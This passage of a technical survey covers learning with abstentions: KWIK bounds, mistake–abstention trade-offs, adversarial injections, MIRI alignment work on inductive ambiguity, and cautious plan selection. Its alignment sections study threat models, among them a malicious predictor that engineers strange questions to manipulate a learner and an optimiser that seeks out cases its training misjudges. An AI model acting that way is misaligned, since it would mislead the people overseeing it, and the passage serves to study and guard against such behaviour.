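| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

(For k = 0 the table gives the exact value, |H| − 1, and for k = 20 the result of majority voting.)

These figures assume that, unlike in the KWIK protocol, the learner hears the right answer in every round, even after a prediction. A KWIK learner would gain nothing from this, since its predictions are always right, but a learner with a mistake budget needs the answer to know when it has made a mistake. Otherwise it could keep making the same one. An assistant will usually be told if it buys the wrong brand of coffee, but it may never find out that it deleted a message its owner would have wanted to read.

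A mistake budget therefore suits decisions whose errors come to light and are easy to correct, such as grocery choices, or cases like the list of conditions, where a learner can confine its errors to unnecessary refusals. It does not suit decisions where one error could be ruinous, because it limits the number of mistakes but not their size, and an adversarial order of cases can place them where they do most harm. The threshold algorithm also takes no account of the stakes. With a million hypotheses and k = 1, it will act even if the action is catastrophic under 999 of them. Allowing mistakes only on minor decisions would require the agent to know beforehand which decisions are serious, as would a large penalty for disaster.

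*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) instead assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and a fixed loss c, between 0 and 1, to an abstention. The learner sees the right answer after a prediction but not after an abstention, the reverse of KWIK. In each round it chooses among K experts, each of which has a way of predicting and a rule for when to abstain. Over T rounds, the expected total loss of one of the paper's algorithms is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K) more than that of the best expert. For 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.1, this comes to about 305. The guarantee covers total loss, so it is suitable only where many small errors together do no more harm than the sum of their individual harms.

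### The Extended Littlestone dimension

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the size of the class, though classes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, define a quantity that determines exactly how often a learner must abstain for each class. It extends the Littlestone dimension, which gives the number of mistakes a learner must make in the worst case if it always has to predict.

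Suppose the assistant may buy a present if its price is within the owner's limit, and the limit is £10, £20, £30 or £40. If the assistant has to predict every time, an adversary can first present a £30 gift, which two of the four limits allow, and then give the opposite answer to whatever the assistant predicts. Two limits remain, and the adversary can force a second mistake with a price that only one of them allows. Littlestone represented the adversary's strategy as a *mistake tree*, with a case at each branching point, an answer on each branch and a hypothesis at each end. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which all the paths are equally long. In this example the dimension is 2, so the best learner makes two mistakes in the worst case.

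If the assistant can abstain and must never be wrong, the adversary does better with a lopsided tree that presents the prices in ascending order.

| Price presented | Answer if the assistant abstains | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | yes | £20, £30, £40 |
| £30 | yes | £30, £40 |
| £40 | yes | £40 |

In an *extended mistake tree*, a solid branch shows what happens if the learner predicts, in which case the adversary always gives the opposite answer. A dashed branch shows the adversary's answer if the learner abstains. Zhang and Chaudhuri call a tree (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k solid branches has at least m steps. The tree in the table is (0, 3)-difficult because an assistant that makes no mistakes has to follow the dashed branches through all three prices.

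This strategy is weaker if the assistant is allowed one mistake. The assistant can predict "yes" at £20, and the adversary can make that prediction wrong only by revealing that the limit is £10, which ends the game after one step. The adversary does better by starting at £30, which guarantees two steps.

The Extended Littlestone dimension, ELdim(H, k), is the largest m for which the class has a (k, m)-difficult tree. For the four limits it is 3 when k = 0 and 2 when k = 1. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that it equals the worst-case number of rounds in which the best deterministic learner either abstains or makes a mistake. This number includes mistakes, unlike the figures in the table for a million hypotheses. When k = 0 there are no mistakes to count, so ELdim(H, 0) is the KWIK bound. It is the kind of single measure that Li and colleagues lacked in 2008, but it applies only to yes-or-no verdicts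 and exact answers.

The learner that achieves this optimum predicts whenever the version space is unanimous and abstains on every contested case once its budget is gone. If it has mistakes left, it compares three numbers: how many more abstentions and mistakes it could face after wrongly predicting yes, after wrongly predicting no, and after abstaining. It chooses the option with the smallest. (The published pseudocode reverses the test for unanimity, but the comments beside it show what is meant.)

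For any finite class, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that ELdim(H, k) is at most the largest t for which

C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. Spending limits reach this bound exactly. For a million limits, it gives 999,999 when k = 0, 1,413 when k = 1, 181 when k = 2 and 31 when k = 5. The threshold algorithm's guarantees are therefore within a factor of about two of the best possible for this class.

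Infinite classes can behave differently. Suppose there are infinitely many possible situations and the owner permits an action in all but at most three of them. If the learner is allowed two mistakes or fewer, no finite number of abstentions is enough, because it can never rule out another exception. If it is allowed three, it can act every time. Unlike the gradual trade in the table, allowing more mistakes helps only once the agent is allowed enough to violate every exception. Spending limits that can take any value between £0 and £100 are worse still. An adversary can keep choosing prices ever closer to the true limit, so no finite number of allowed mistakes and abstentions is enough.

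### Running time

Like the enumeration algorithm, the threshold algorithm is impractical for very large classes, because it has to count how many hypotheses lead to each verdict. Sayedi and colleagues therefore designed faster methods for particular classes.

One method learns *monotone disjunctions*, which are rules that output yes if at least one of certain features is present. For example, an assistant that plans meals for a guest with unknown allergies must learn such a rule, since a dish is dangerous if it contains any ingredient the guest is allergic to. The assistant sorts the n ingredients into harmful, harmless and undecided. It rejects any dish with a harmful ingredient and accepts any dish whose ingredients are all harmless. If one ingredient is undecided and the rest are harmless, it abstains, and the answer shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If two or more are undecided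 and none is harmful, it predicts that the dish is dangerous. If this prediction is wrong, all the undecided ingredients in the dish must be harmless.

Each mistake settles at least two ingredients and each abstention settles one. With n ingredients, the assistant therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. With 20 ingredients and four mistakes, it abstains at most 12 times, whereas an assistant that had to be right every time might have to abstain 1,048,575 times. Every mistake is a false alarm about a harmless dish. A more elaborate version, which also remembers which pairs contain at least one harmful ingredient, makes at most n/3 mistakes and abstains at most 3n/2 − 3M times.

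For rules that compare a weighted sum with zero, the version space is a region in the space of possible weights. The learner can draw random points from this region and see what share of them give each verdict, without listing the region's members or measuring its volume exactly. The method needs some margin between the positive and negative cases, because otherwise the region could shrink to almost nothing.

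A strict unanimity rule needs even less information, because the learner only has to know whether any hypotheses that fit the data disagree on the new case. Balsubramani describes how to check this with an ordinary learning algorithm. The learner finds one hypothesis that fits the data, then searches for another that also fits but gives the opposite answer on the new case. If it finds one, it abstains. The check is fast whenever finding a fitting hypothesis is fast, even if the class is infinite.

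### Cases that arrive at random

The enormous bounds above arise when an adversary chooses the cases. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, as in Rivest and Sloan's model, most of them may lie outside the disagreement region. In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what share of new cases a classifier could decide if it trains on m random examples and must then never be wrong.

No classifier that is guaranteed to be right whenever it gives a verdict can decide more cases than the unanimity rule. If a classifier gives a verdict on a case where the version space is divided, some hypothesis in the version space fits all the data equally well and gives the opposite verdict. The classifier is wrong if that hypothesis is the true one. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) therefore gives the largest share of cases that a never-wrong classifier can decide as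 one minus the probability of the disagreement region.

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier abstains on at most a fraction

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of new cases. In the earlier calculation based on Rivest and Sloan, 100 candidates, an abstention rate of 5 per cent and δ = 0.01 required about 18,400 examples. This formula requires about 1,480. The earlier argument made each surviving candidate accurate enough that their errors would add up to little. El-Yaniv and Wiener considered the version space as a whole. If its members disagreed on more than 5 per cent of cases, a random example would probably have fallen among those cases and removed some of them. There are at most 2^|H| possible version spaces, which is where the term |H| ln 2 comes from.

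Random cases do not always help when the hypothesis class is infinite. Balsubramani reproduces El-Yaniv and Wiener's example of points on two separate arcs in a plane, with positive cases on one arc and negative cases on the other. The hypotheses are straight lines dividing positive from negative. The task is easy for an ordinary learner, because any line between the arcs classifies every point correctly. But each arc is curved, so for any new point on it there is a line that cuts this point off from all the examples seen so far. The lines that fit the data therefore always disagree about a new point, and the classifier abstains with probability one, however many examples it has.

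### Random cases mixed with adversarial ones

An assistant's work is probably a mixture of random and adversarial cases. Most of its decisions may come from a household's routine, interrupted by unusual events and by people who want to exploit it. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) model such a mixture in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a random case from a fixed distribution or a case inserted by an adversary. The adversary may insert any number of cases, and the learner is never told which ones were inserted, but the answers are always correct. Mistakes count in every round, while abstentions count only on random cases.

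This model makes continuous spending limits learnable. The assistant approves any price below one the owner has approved, rejects any price above one she has rejected, and abstains in the gap between. After n random prices, the next random price is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. It can fall in the gap only if it is the closest of them to the true limit from below or from above, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). Adding these probabilities over T random prices gives roughly 2 log T abstentions on average, or fewer than 20 for 10,000 prices, with no mistakes. The adversary's prices can only narrow the gap, because the answers to them are correct.

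The owner may still have to answer far more than 20 questions. The model does not penalize abstaining on an inserted case, but somebody has to deal with the case, and an adversary can insert a price in the gap every time. Under this model, unusual cases need not worsen the assistant's performance on ordinary ones, but the owner's total workload is not limited.

For many other classes, a learner that must never be wrong still abstains too much, even on random cases. Goel and colleagues explain this with the *star number*, the largest s for which the class contains a central hypothesis and s others that each differ from it on exactly one of s cases, with a different case for each. In effect, it is the size of the largest singleton problem in the class. Spending limits have a star number of 2. If the star number s is finite, the learner abstains on at most about s log T random cases. If it is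 infinite, no never-wrong learner can guarantee that its abstention rate will fall towards zero for every distribution.

Even intervals have an infinite star number. Suppose the owner accepts phone calls during two periods of the day, but the second is short and callers rarely ring then. Between any two times at which she has refused a call, there could be a short period when she would accept one, so an assistant that must never be wrong has to keep asking. Goel and colleagues suggest a rule that allows some mistakes. The assistant predicts "yes" between two neighbouring approved times and "no" between two neighbouring refused times, and abstains only between an approved time and a neighbouring refused one. Each mistake reveals a boundary that the assistant had not known about. For d intervals, it makes a number of mistakes proportional to d and abstains on at most 2d log T random cases.

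Their general algorithm extends this idea to any class with a finite *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. A class *shatters* a group of cases if it contains a hypothesis for every possible combination of verdicts on them, and its VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group it shatters. For spending limits, d is 1, because no limit could allow a higher price while forbidding a lower one. The learner must know the distribution of the random cases so that it can calculate ρ_k, the probability that the current version space shatters k of them, as a measure of how much uncertainty remains.

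The learner begins with k = d. For each new case, it works out what ρ_k would become after a "yes" and after a "no". If both values would be at least 60 per cent of the present one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the verdict that leaves the larger value, so a mistake reduces ρ_k by at least 40 per cent. Once ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the learner moves on to k − 1 and applies the same rule, continuing down to k = 1. When ρ_1, the probability that a random case is contested, has fallen to 1/T, the learner abstains on every contested case from then on.

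Abstentions on random cases are rare. If the version space would still shatter the same k cases after either answer to a new case, it shatters all k + 1 together, and the algorithm works at level k only when groups of k + 1 random cases are very unlikely to be shattered. Goel and colleagues give bounds of d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected abstentions on random cases. These bounds hold even if nobody answers when the learner abstains. The learner then learns only from the outcomes of its own predictions, so an assistant of this kind would learn its owner's values partly by acting against them.

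Heinzler's master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrected inaccuracies in these proofs and revised the algorithm accordingly. She also analysed a version of the spending-limit problem in which some answers are randomly wrong. A single answer is then no longer enough to move the edge of the gap, so the learner has to decide how much evidence it needs before moving it.

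Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the bounds by combining all the levels into one weighted sum,

ρ_0 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ_0 = 1 as long as any hypothesis is left. The learner abstains if both possible answers would leave more than three quarters of this sum, so each mistake removes at least a quarter of it. The sum starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the mistakes to d log(1 + β)/log(4/3). The expected number of abstentions on random cases is at most 2T/β. A designer can thus choose β to favour fewer mistakes or fewer abstentions. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and β = T, the bounds are 320 mistakes and two abstentions, compared with about 920 and 60 from the formulas of 2023.

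These results require the learner to know how often each type of case occurs. Without that knowledge, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is much higher. Edelman and Goel proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that it can grow as fast as √T, even for a class of VC dimension 1. Their adversary presents blocks of cases from different distributions, only one of which is the real one. The learner cannot tell which, so it has to risk mistakes in every block or abstain in every block. For general classes, Yu and Blanchard gave the first upper bound, of order T^(3/4), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026). Blanchard and colleagues then showed that, apart from constant factors, the best achievable total is √(dT), or about 316 for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

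The √(dT) result assumes that the adversary fixes all its insertions in advance, which is a poor description of an assistant whose decisions affect what people ask it next. When the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues have upper bounds only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers, and these bounds contain a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of features. With ten features, that factor alone is 100,000, so the bound is too large to be informative about the first 10,000 decisions.

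## Alignment researchers take up the rule for human values, 2014 to 2016

In the mid-2010s, researchers at MIRI were looking for safety methods that would still work for systems far more capable than any at the time. Taylor and colleagues focused on guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They conceded that this may seem extreme for ordinary machine learning, but considered it essential where one small mistake could be catastrophic. They cited KWIK as a precedent.

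### Why guarantees for random cases were not enough

A guarantee for randomly drawn cases allows a system to be wrong about rare ones, and a capable system may seek them out. Soares discusses a proposal for a machine that produces as many signs of human happiness as possible. He describes each outcome by three quantities: the number of human-shaped things that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the things that seem happy are people about two metres tall. The highest counts lie far outside it, among tiny machines that mimic happiness. A system trained on ordinary life might correctly judge almost all the cases it was likely to meet there and still choose one it misjudges, because it searches for whatever scores highest.

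Other people can also change the cases a system has to classify. Taylor and colleagues imagine an army that disguises its tanks after learning that its enemy uses a system to recognise them. They note that spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters.

A mistake bound does not require cases to be random, but it doesn't specify which decisions will be wrong. Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the 2016 paper, objected in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* that one of those mistakes could be pivotal. Taylor and colleagues made a similar objection to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels that includes the right one about, for example, 95 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, about 50 sets would miss the right label. The method also assumes that the order of cases carries no information, which is only slightly weaker than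 assuming random draws.

### The tank parable

A system can ask about a gap in its training data only if it notices the gap. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, included the problem of noticing such gaps in MIRI's research programme. In an edition titled *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, they ask how a system could identify the dimensions that its training data neglect, and suggest that it could generate questions that resemble its training examples but differ along a neglected dimension. Taylor and colleagues call the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. The system has to recognise when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and ask a person only then.

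They illustrate it with a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well that the researchers become suspicious. They find that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to judge brightness.

Taylor and colleagues call this story a parable, as does Soares, and *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, calls it an old fable. The details vary. In Soares's version the network looks for tanks hidden in a wood, and the tanks appear on the cloudy day, while in Arbital's version they appear on sunny days. The story therefore illustrates the mistake but is not evidence that any army made it. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them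 about his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to identify bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy from the size of the bubbles in the slides. The bubbles differed because the laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days.

In the tank story, two hypotheses fit the training pictures. One classifies by type of tank and the other by brightness. They disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so a KWIK learner with both in its class would output ⊥ when shown a picture of one. A person would then label the tank American, and the learner would discard the brightness hypothesis. Instead of waiting to be shown such a picture, an *active learner*, which chooses its own questions, could generate one or, more realistically, find one in a large collection of unlabelled pictures.

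### Tumours and killing everyone

In the discussion below her post, Taylor sketched how such a learner might acquire a moral concept. A reader had suggested trying the framework on imagined failures, such as a machine that cures cancer by killing everyone. In Taylor's example, a system starts with four hypotheses about what is good and asks its programmer two questions. Two of the hypotheses concern quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how healthy they are.

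| Hypothesis | Is removing a tumour good? | Is killing everyone good? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is good | no | no |
| Cancer is bad | yes | yes |
| QALYs are good | yes | no |
| QALYs are bad | no | yes |

The programmer answers "yes" to the question about the tumour, which leaves "cancer is bad" and "QALYs are good". These two hypotheses disagree about killing everyone, which would end all cancer but also all QALYs. The system asks about this, the programmer answers "no", and only "QALYs are good" remains. A system that had settled on "cancer is bad" after the first answer would have had no reason to ask again.

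Each question eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, which requires a question that divides them evenly. Taylor noted that no such question exists when the hypothesis class includes a rule and many variants that each differ from it in a single case, like the singletons of the previous section. She expected a class of computer programs to have this problem. A learner might avoid it by preferring the plain rule, which has a shorter description, but she did not know whether that would work.

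The reader suspected that the example depended mostly on the choice of hypothesis class. Taylor largely agreed, saying that a class tends to be either hard to divide evenly or not very general.

### One hundred experts

In the cancer example, the system chooses its questions and each answer is final. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* gives Taylor's version for a setting where questions arrive in any order and answers are probabilistic. A learner has to predict how a person would answer yes-or-no questions. It consults 100 prediction programs, called experts, at least one of which is good. For each question, every expert gives a probability that the person would say yes.

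The learner considers only the experts that have done well so far. If their probabilities all lie within ε of each other, it outputs one of those probabilities. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, receives the person's answer, and rewards or penalises each expert according to its prediction.

Suppose ε is 0.1. If the experts' probabilities for "yes" range from 0.88 to 0.93, the learner predicts. If one expert gives 0.9 and another gives 0.3, it asks. A "yes" is then evidence against the second expert, because the first gave that answer three times the probability, but it does not refute the second, which gave "yes" a nonzero probability. A "no" would count against the first expert by a factor of seven, since the first gave that answer 0.1 and the second gave it 0.7. If ten such questions produce nine yeses and one no, the first expert has assigned those answers a probability 3⁹/7, or about 2,800, times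 as high as the second has. The learner can then reasonably stop consulting the second expert.

An expert that is wrong only about cases that never arise is never ruled out, but it does no harm. If one of those cases does arise, the expert disagrees with the good one, so the learner asks.

### Odd questions

A learner that looks for the most informative question may ask one that no sensible person would think to ask. Soares raised an early form of this objection when he worried about a system that asks about wind patterns before it asks about brains. Arbital describes a tank classifier that already sorts pictures by brightness and is searching for the exact boundary. It shows its user random pixels at various intermediate levels of brightness, and the confused user labels them all "not tanks". The classifier then counts only quite sunny pictures as tanks, so the questions have only made its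 wrong concept more precise.

Arbital's article therefore distinguishes finding the exact boundary of a concept from noticing that the user could have meant a different concept. It suggests blocking the concept the system has already learned, then retraining the system on the same data to see whether it learns something substantially different. In the tank story, a system that could no longer use brightness might discover the shapes of the tanks. The article also suggests generating new instances of the learned concept and checking whether a second system can tell them apart from the real positive examples. Bright pictures without tanks would be easy to tell apart from photographs of tanks, which would show that the learned concept had left something out.

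One issue was whether designers could rely on an intelligent system to work out which questions matter to people. Soares and Fallenstein observe that it takes no detailed knowledge of psychology to see that people care more about whether a human-shaped thing is human than about whether there is a breeze. A reader of the Arbital article argued similarly that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two competing classifications, so the difficulty was in motivating it to use this ability. Another participant replied that if the system is still learning by induction what a "user" is and what a user wants, its designers cannot assume that it has already solved this problem. The reader agreed that easier inferences could guide harder ones only if designers thought carefully about how far to trust the earliest ones.

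The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a more hostile source of odd questions. His *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that gives some weight to the hypothesis that its observations come from a simulation, which someone may be running to mislead it. This hypothesis could match the ordinary one except in a few strategically chosen situations. Taylor pointed out in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* that a malicious predictor could exploit a learner that searches for disagreements. The malicious predictor could disagree with the good one about a strange question to get the learner to ask a person that question, with bad results.

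She proposed to fix this by letting the questions come from the system's ordinary work, as in KWIK. A malicious predictor can then wait for a suitable question, but it cannot invent one, and a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be dangerous to ask. She hoped to prove that the number of questions would grow little faster than the number of predictors.

The drawback is that the learner no longer controls when it has to ask. Two predictors might first disagree during an emergency, when nobody has time to answer. Taylor proposed a limited search ahead, in which the system tries to predict upcoming questions and asks early about any that its predictors dispute. The search must not examine the predictors' internal workings or consider a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could again find the strange questions that a malicious predictor had prepared. This is only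 a partial solution, since a weak search will miss some questions that later turn out to be urgent.

### Translating "killing everyone" for a machine

Another participant in the discussion of Taylor's example objected that "killing everyone" is a very high-level and ambiguous concept. The programmer understands the phrase, but the system has to connect it to its own model of the world before it can apply any hypothesis to it. Taylor agreed, and said that any use of concept learning faces this problem, called *ontology identification*. A learner could be trained on written descriptions of moral decisions, but it would then need to describe its own plans in the same form. If people can't understand its internal model, nobody knows how to produce or check those descriptions.

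Soares gives an example with a much simpler goal, producing diamond. The programmers label outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of physics. Later the system adopts a better model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so all the outcomes the system considers likely seem to contain no diamond. Its choices then depend on the tiny probability that the world contains fundamental carbon atoms after all.

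The unanimity rule could miss this failure. If every hypothesis in the version space refers to atoms, they all assign every outcome a value of zero in the new model. Because they agree, the learner has no reason to ask.

Taylor replied that concept learning might at least recover the concepts people use, and their values as expressed in those concepts. Someone would still have to map these concepts onto the machine's model, which she did not consider a concept-learning problem. Soares suggested that a system could keep its original observations and work out again what the labels referred to whenever its model improved. He thought this promising but said it needed new ideas before anyone could state it precisely.

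### Only small or simple classes

Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and weighted sums of a few features. They proposed extending KWIK to richer classes such as neural networks, and expected this to require different statistical assumptions. It was an open question which guarantees would still hold. They also wanted to weaken the realizability assumption.

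Taylor and colleagues saw some promise in letting the learner ask for more than labels. They cite work by Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues in which a learner can propose a hypothesis and request a counterexample, which in some cases makes learning exponentially faster. If an owner permits an action in every situation but one, the learner could propose "always permitted", and a single counterexample would reveal the exception, which might otherwise take a million questions to find. But the owner would have to understand the hypothesis well enough to find a counterexample, and Taylor and colleagues thought complex systems might need more transparent hypotheses to make this possible.

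Another proposal was to use Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for each setting of a model's parameters. If a tank classifier has a variable for how much brightness matters, and its data leave that variable uncertain, its classification of an American tank in sunshine will automatically be uncertain too. It is hard to include the right variables and to track the probabilities efficiently.

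### A joint distribution over all answers

Taylor and colleagues also considered replacing the list of competing hypotheses with a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of answers to all the questions a system might face. For example, the tank classifier might have to label two pictures, an American tank in sunshine and a Soviet tank under cloud.

| American tank in sunshine | Soviet tank under cloud | Probability |
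|---|---|---|
| "American" | "Soviet" | ½ |
| "Soviet" | "American" | ½ |
| "American" | "American" | 0 |
| "Soviet" | "Soviet" | 0 |

Tank types and brightness do not appear in the table, but it contains the same ambiguity. Each picture has an even chance of either label, and the answer for one determines the answer for the other, so one question is enough. With 30 yes-or-no questions, the table would have more than a billion rows, so a real system would need a good approximation.

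Taylor and colleagues thought that useful guarantees might be possible if the distribution contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it is a mixture of a good distribution G and some others:

P = αG + (1 − α)B,

where α is the weight of the good part and B stands for the rest. Whatever answers arrive, P gives them at least α times the probability that G does. Measured in bits, its total prediction loss can therefore exceed G's by at most log₂(1/α). For α = 1/1,000 this is just under ten bits. Each time G is certain of the right answer and P gives it only an even chance, P loses one bit relative to G, so this can happen at most nine times.

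That limit applies only to questions whose answers the system receives. In Christiano's setting, far more questions arise each day than people have time to answer, so the system could keep making the same bad predictions in situations nobody checks. He considered this a more fundamental danger than a few catastrophic errors, and asked whether the predictor's own output could show which questions most needed an answer. A list of hypotheses would show where they disagree, but a single joint distribution does not separate its good part from the rest.

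Later work pursued three of the directions these researchers left open: Bayesian versions of the unanimity rule, ways to weaken the realizability assumption, and guarantees for richer hypothesis classes when only some of the cases are random.

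## From judging single cases to judging whole plans

The learners described so far judge one case at a time, such as a purchase or a picture. A planning agent chooses a whole course of action, which may pass through thousands of situations. Checking each step separately can mislead it in two ways. Suppose all hypotheses agree on the value of every step to within 0.1. Over 100 steps these differences can add up to 10, which may be more than the whole plan is worth. Disagreements can also cancel. If one step damages a lawn and the next repairs it, hypotheses that differ about how much a damaged lawn matters will differ about both steps. They can still agree about the plan, because it leaves the lawn as it was.

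A planner also needs a rule for steps on which its learner outputs ⊥. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* has the agent explore such steps, as in R-max. Before each attempt, the agent tells a teacher how much reward it expects to earn, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if the teacher could clearly earn more. An overconfident agent therefore gets no help and learns from its own mistakes, which saves the teacher's time when mistakes do little harm. But an agent that is unsure what people value needs help most when it is overconfident, so it must judge its plans differently.

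### Three tests of agreement

A *plan*, π, specifies an action for every situation the agent may meet. (Reinforcement learning calls it a policy.) Let Φ(π) be the list of totals that the plan is expected to produce for each feature that might matter, such as deliveries made or damage done. A value hypothesis is now a list of weights, w, and the value of the plan under that hypothesis is

w·Φ(π) = w₁Φ₁(π) + … + w_dΦ_d(π).

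The agent knows what each plan leads to, but not which weights in the version space V are right. Agreement about a plan can mean three different things.

- **The best-plan test.** The plan is at least as good as every other available plan under every w in V.
- **The default test.** The plan is at least as good as a default plan π₀, such as doing nothing, under every w in V.
- **The value test.** The highest and lowest values of the plan under the weights in V differ by at most ε.

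The value test comes closest to KWIK, where a prediction has to be accurate to within ε. The test needs a common scale for all the hypotheses. Doubling all the weights in a hypothesis doesn't change how it ranks plans, but it doubles the values and so changes the gap between that hypothesis and the others. The other two tests only compare plans under the same hypothesis, so scale doesn't affect them. Passing the value test is also not enough to justify acting, since all the hypotheses may agree that a plan is worth −50.

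The default test matches most closely what a cautious assistant needs to know. We can write it as

min over w in V of w·(Φ(π) − Φ(π₀)) ≥ 0.

If linear constraints describe V, this is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even with many unknown weights. The owner's answers supply such constraints. If she prefers plan a to plan b, the agent learns that w·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0 and discards all weights that violate this.

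Economists have studied a similar rule. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the usual assumption that a person can rank any two options and adds an assumption of inertia, meaning that she leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. As *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) explains, the person in Bewley's theory has a single utility function but a set of probability distributions, and one option beats another only if it is better under all of them. She is unsure what will happen, while the assistant is unsure what its owner values, but the calculation has the same form. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one. The person in these theories stays with the status quo when her candidate distributions disagree about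 which option is better, whereas an assistant can ask its owner.

### Deliveries and garden damage

Suppose the household assistant controls a delivery robot whose routes cross its owner's garden. Two features matter, the number of deliveries and the units of damage to the garden. Each delivery is worth 1, which fixes the scale. Each unit of damage is worth v, which could be anything from −5 to 0, so each hypothesis has the form w = (1, v). The default is to leave the robot in the shed, which produces (0, 0).

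| Plan | Deliveries | Damage | Value for v from −5 to 0 | Value for v from −2.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 10 | 1 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 |
| Large | 100 | 30 | −50 to 100 | 25 to 100 |

At first the small plan passes the default test, because it is worth at least 5 whatever the owner thinks about her garden. The large plan fails, because it could be worth −50. The assistant can carry out the small plan without asking, but has to ask before carrying out the large one. Neither plan passes the best-plan test, because the large plan is best if the owner does not mind damage at all, and the small plan is best if she minds it as much as the hypotheses allow.

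The assistant can learn about the large plan without asking about it directly. Suppose it asks whether ten deliveries would be worth four units of damage, and the owner says yes. Then 10 + 4v ≥ 0, so v is at least −2.5. As the last column of the table shows, the large plan is now worth at least 25, so it passes the default test. It also passes the best-plan test, because it beats the small plan by at least 17.5. The assistant now knows to choose the large plan, but the plan's value is still uncertain by 75, so it fails the value test for any smaller tolerance.

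If the owner had said no, v would have been below −2.5 and the large plan would have been worth between −50 and 25, so the assistant would have had to ask another question. The inference from a small trade to a large plan also depends on the form of the hypotheses, in which the thirtieth unit of damage matters exactly as much as the first.

### Why stronger planning leads to more disagreement

A more capable robot can find more plans, and the extra plans are likely to involve harder trade-offs. Suppose the first deliveries use the garden path, and later ones require shortcuts across the flower beds. The robot's best guess is that v = −1.

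| Deliveries | Damage | Value if v = −1 | Lowest value for v from −5 to 0 | Lowest value for v from −2.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 34 | 10 | 25 |
| 70 | 15 | 55 | −5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | −50 | 25 |

A robot that acts on its best guess about the owner's values and can find only the first two plans will make 40 deliveries. It uses no caution, but its plan happens to be better than the default under every hypothesis. A robot with the same guess that can find all four plans will make 100 deliveries, which may be much worse than leaving it in the shed. The second robot is only better at finding plans that score well under the guess, and the higher-scoring plans cause more damage, about which the hypotheses disagree.

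The problem comes from giving up more of something whose value is uncertain for each additional delivery, not from the size of the plan itself. If the robot could repeat the small plan ten times, it would make 100 deliveries with 10 units of damage, which is worth at least 50 under every hypothesis.

A robot that applies the default test would make 40 deliveries and ask before doing more. Better planning therefore leads to more questions, or to more missed opportunities if nobody answers. Once the owner has accepted four units of damage in return for ten deliveries, all four plans pass the default test. The plan with 70 deliveries now has the largest guaranteed gain, although 100 would be best if the owner did not mind damage. No plan passes the best-plan test, even though the same answer was enough for one to pass when there were fewer plans to compare.

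### Planning with imprecise rewards

Computer scientists had worked on plans with uncertain values before alignment researchers took up the unanimity rule. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the world but knows only some linear constraints on the rewards. These constraints may come from experts, or from a user's behaviour or answers to questions. Regan and Boutilier treat every combination of a situation and an action as a separate feature, instead of using a list of features like deliveries and damage. The value of a plan is again a weighted sum of feature totals. Each total is the number of times the plan is expected to produce that combination, with later occurrences counting for less.

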